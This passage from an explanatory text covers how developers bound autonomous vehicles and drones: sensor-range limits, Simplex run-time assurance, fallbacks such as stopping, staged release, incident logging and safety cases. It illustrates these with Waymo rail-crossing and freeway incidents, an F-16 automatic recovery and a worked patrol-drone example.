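Measurements can help a developer decide where to set a bound. In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri start from a UN rule that an automated lane-keeping system must detect objects at least 150 metres ahead to drive at 130 km/h. In their simulation, a camera's range was 204.8 metres by day but only 135 metres at night, so they excluded night driving at that speed. Adding lidar raised the night range to 193.4 metres, which would satisfy the rule. A developer can therefore compare the price of a sensor with the value of the driving that a bound rules out. The simulation covered one village scene and no rain or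 fog, so a real specification would need many more measurements.

### A simple controller that can take over

If complex software enforces its own limits, one fault can break both the software and the limits, so engineers often use a separate, much simpler component to enforce them. In a design called Simplex, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a decision module checks that the machine stays within a safe region. If the machine is about to leave that region, the module switches to a safety controller. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) explains that the safety controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to test exhaustively.

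Simplex is one form of run-time assurance, in which a component checks commands while the system is running and changes the unsafe ones. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. A cockpit alarm sounded and his instructor shouted over the radio, but he was unconscious and could not respond. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the "complex controller" here, and the system could correct the aircraft's path without detecting why he had stopped flying.

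The decision module has to act before the machine breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. It has not hit anything, but it is no longer safe, because no available action can prevent the crash. For the patrol drone, let *d* be the distance to the edge of its area, *v* its speed towards the edge, and *a* the rate at which it can slow down. It is safe only if

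*d* ≥ *v*<sup>2</sup> / 2*a*

At 15 metres per second, with *a* = 3 m/s², the backup has to start braking 37.5 metres from the edge. If a tailwind reduces *a* to 2 m/s², the drone needs 56 metres to stop and overshoots the edge by almost 19. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee becomes invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model behind it. The developer can plan for the worst wind, but the drone will then have to slow down earlier on calm days too. Even a simple safeguard can fail if it rests on a wrong assumption, as the altitude filter did in the Hakuto-R lunar lander crash.

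Some good backup controllers are too complex to prove safe beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. In the paper's simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

Aviation already has a standard for these designs, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for drones. It covers the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, and requires them to meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment sets. The complex function can then be something that conventional certification would reject, such as a car component or software whose source code is unavailable. The developer can also update it with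 less recertification. ASTM does not present the design as suitable for every use.

Run-time assurance works best for limits that engineers can state as a measurement, such as height above the ground. A payment system can similarly refuse any purchase over £500 that an AI agent attempts, whatever the agent's reasoning. Nobody can write an equally simple check for "buy only what the office needs".

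### No fallback is safe everywhere

If a car can no longer interpret its surroundings, stopping on a quiet street may only inconvenience residents, but stopping on a railway crossing may kill its passengers.

Waymo's robotaxis have stopped on tracks at least twice in 2026. On January 7, one stopped on light-rail tracks in Phoenix as a train approached, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1541*. Its passenger got out, and the empty car continued along the tracks near another train. WMMO's *Waymo car drives on train tracks; passenger runs from vehicle* adds that the area was under construction. On November 17, another got stuck at a crossing in San Diego with the gates down and the lights flashing, then reversed through a gate arm, according to *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents. Neither case involved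 a reported collision with a train. In San Diego, breaking the gate was probably better than waiting on the tracks, but a strict rule against hitting barriers would have kept the car there.

Other fallbacks have the same weakness:

| Fallback | Where it works | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Quiet street | Railway crossing |
| Return to base | Drone with a full battery and a clear route | Drone whose route home now passes through smoke |
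| Hand over to a person | Alert driver with plenty of time | Driver who has fallen asleep |
| Continue slowly | Narrow tunnel | Flooded road |

A system could choose its fallback based on its location, but the failure that triggered the fallback may also have left it unable to determine where it is. It is safer to plan ahead to avoid stopping in dangerous places. Human drivers learn not to enter a railway crossing until there is room on the other side. A car that follows this rule should rarely need to stop on the tracks, though it will sometimes hold up the drivers behind it.

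Conditions can also change during a manoeuvre. When rain begins, for example, a car's following distance can become too short. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* proposes two thresholds for this case, one based on whether the car can still brake hard enough to avoid a collision and the other on how long it needs to restore a safe gap. The car uses them to decide whether to continue or start its fallback.

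A new UN regulation for driverless vehicles requires developers to plan for a human who doesn't respond. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a system that relies on a person to take over must first check that the person is ready. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs records that the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with this phrase in one of the regulation's tables. The new term is more accurate, since a stopped car can still be in danger or in the way. A fallback that is harmless for one car may also be harmful when hundreds use it at once, as in the San Francisco power cut.

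### Information from outside

Operators can avoid some fallbacks by finding out about trouble before the system gets there. For example, they can route the drone around events that somebody already knows about, such as a festival with a permit. If such events make up half the unplanned situations in the reserve, this reduces the expected number on a full patrol from 1.2 to 0.6, about as much as halving the area would, and takes only a few phone calls and some small detours.

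Weather forecasts set less precise limits than permits do. Waymo tracked a storm approaching the San Francisco Bay Area and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. But the forecast could not identify which junctions would flood, and one car still ended up blocking a flooded junction. Another broke down elsewhere in the city, and Waymo paused the whole service at around 11 a.m.

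After the freeway ban and the San Diego trolley incident, transport officials there called for more local control over how driverless vehicles operate (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). Their case is reasonable because local authorities often have more detailed information, and a city knows about its own roadworks and parades before a company does. But a company operating in 15 cities might then face 15 sets of rules. A shared feed of road closures would provide much of the benefit without that problem, if the cities keep it current and nobody can tamper with it.

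### Releasing a system in stages

A developer can also introduce a system to new conditions gradually, which limits the harm a fault does before the developer can respond but makes the launch much slower. Suppose a fault in a self-driving car causes a failure once every 100,000 km on average, each car drives 200 km a day, and the company takes a week after the first failure to understand it and stop the service. A fleet of 1,000 cars would have about 14 more failures in that week, while a fleet of 10 would probably have none (the average is 0.14). But the first failure would take 50 days on average to appear in the small fleet, compared with half a day in the large one.

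Waymo's use of freeways followed this pattern. According to Paoletto, its cars drove on California highways for years before the company offered the public freeway rides in November 2025. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo had started freeway service in only five of its operating areas. Its cars still began driving into closed lanes about five months after the public launch, a problem the earlier stages had not removed. Staging by road type can miss conditions that are rare on those roads. New cities also bring unfamiliar conditions, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they are not prepared for.

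An operator that releases a system in stages needs to be able to return to an earlier stage. Paoletto reports that while Waymo's driverless cars are off the freeways, the company plans to keep testing there with a trained specialist in the car who can take over. Waymo can then still gather evidence about closed lanes.

### Records of what the system did

Records can't prevent the first accident, but investigators need them to find its cause. If a firefighting drone drops foam on a barbecue, they will want the heat image, the software version, the operator's instruction and the map of restricted areas the drone had loaded. Without the map, they might blame the software for an operator's mistake.

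The UN regulation requires driverless vehicles to have a data storage system, as Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a proposed correction to the draft that made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it.

A recording of the last seven seconds would have been enough for the crash in Tempe, where Uber's software first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It would have been too short for the Ingenuity helicopter, whose navigation began to fail about 12 seconds before the team lost contact. For Hakuto-R, it would have shown the lander falling with empty tanks, but not its earlier pass over the crater rim. Developers therefore need to save the last moments before a crash and also certain events whenever they occur, such as the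 software's decision to reject a sensor.

AI agents need complete logs because a failure may not involve a crash or other event that would trigger a recording. OpenAI and Anthropic discovered several intrusions only by searching the records of old runs. But long records are expensive to store and may contain other people's private data.

### Who has to check a limit

The way a limit is enforced can change who is responsible for keeping to it. Suppose a drone's manual gives a maximum wind speed of 40 km/h. The operator then has a duty to check the wind before each flight. If the developer instead fits a wind sensor that prevents take-off above 40 km/h, the operator can reasonably rely on it, and the developer has a duty to make sure it works. An operator who disables the sensor to finish a patrol is again responsible for checking the wind.

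Enforcing a limit with an automatic lock is usually safer than relying on people to check it, because people forget and a working lock applies the limit every time. But people also stop checking once they trust the lock, so a faulty lock can be worse than none. A lock also covers only the conditions it measures. The operator still has to check the others, such as whether there is a festival in the reserve where the system will operate.

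The developer and the operator need a common record of which limits each of them is looking after. A safety case can provide one. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a structured argument, based on evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. More generally, a safety case argues that a system is safe for a stated use. For the drone, the main claim might be that it can patrol the 16 km² outside the village for six hours without unreasonable risk to people on the ground. That claim depends on several others:

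| Supporting claim | Evidence | Who keeps it true |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stays inside its area | Braking tests in winds up to 40 km/h | Developer |
| It does not take off in stronger wind | Tests of the sensor and lock | Developer |
| No public event is taking place in the area | Permits checked before each flight | Operator |
| Unplanned situations are rare | Records of earlier patrols | Operator collects them; developer reviews them |

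If the operator sends the drone over a festival, the third claim is false and the argument no longer supports the flight, even if the drone works perfectly. If the drone overshoots its boundary in a light wind, the developer's evidence was wrong.

*UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) dates the UN regulation to June 24, 2026. The regulation takes a safety-case approach and puts the duties on manufacturers, who must also keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform in use (UN News, 2026). Monitoring is essential because a safety case can become outdated. Each Waymo car that drove into a closed lane was evidence against any claim that the fleet could handle roadworks.

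A safety case takes a lot of work to write, and the people writing it usually want to conclude that the system is safe. They may overlook an assumption or fail to revisit it. If ispace's engineers had listed the flat landing site as an assumption behind their altitude filter, the move to a crater would have given them a clear reason to test the filter again. But they could have listed it only if someone had realised that the filter depended on the terrain.

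### Do tight limits defeat the purpose?

People often use autonomous systems in places that are too large, remote or dangerous for them to watch, so a drone that is only allowed to fly where nothing unexpected happens might not be worth buying.

Run-time assurance partly answers this objection because it separates safety from performance. As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, the monitor changes a command only when safety requires it, so developers can design the complex controller as ambitiously as they like within the safe region. The F-16's system intervened only when the student was about to hit the ground. Such limits can even increase the use of autonomy, since ASTM's standard is meant to enable functions that developers have struggled to certify. Limits can also be loosened as evidence accumulates, or an advance control directive could permit wider action in named circumstances.

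The objection is stronger when the risky part of the job is also the valuable part. If most wildfires start near the village, a drone that avoids it is of little use. The operator could have a ranger patrol those 4 km² on foot and leave the other 16 to the drone. If no ranger is available, the operator has to weigh the danger of leaving the village unwatched against a 62% chance that the drone will encounter something nobody planned for during a six-hour patrol there.
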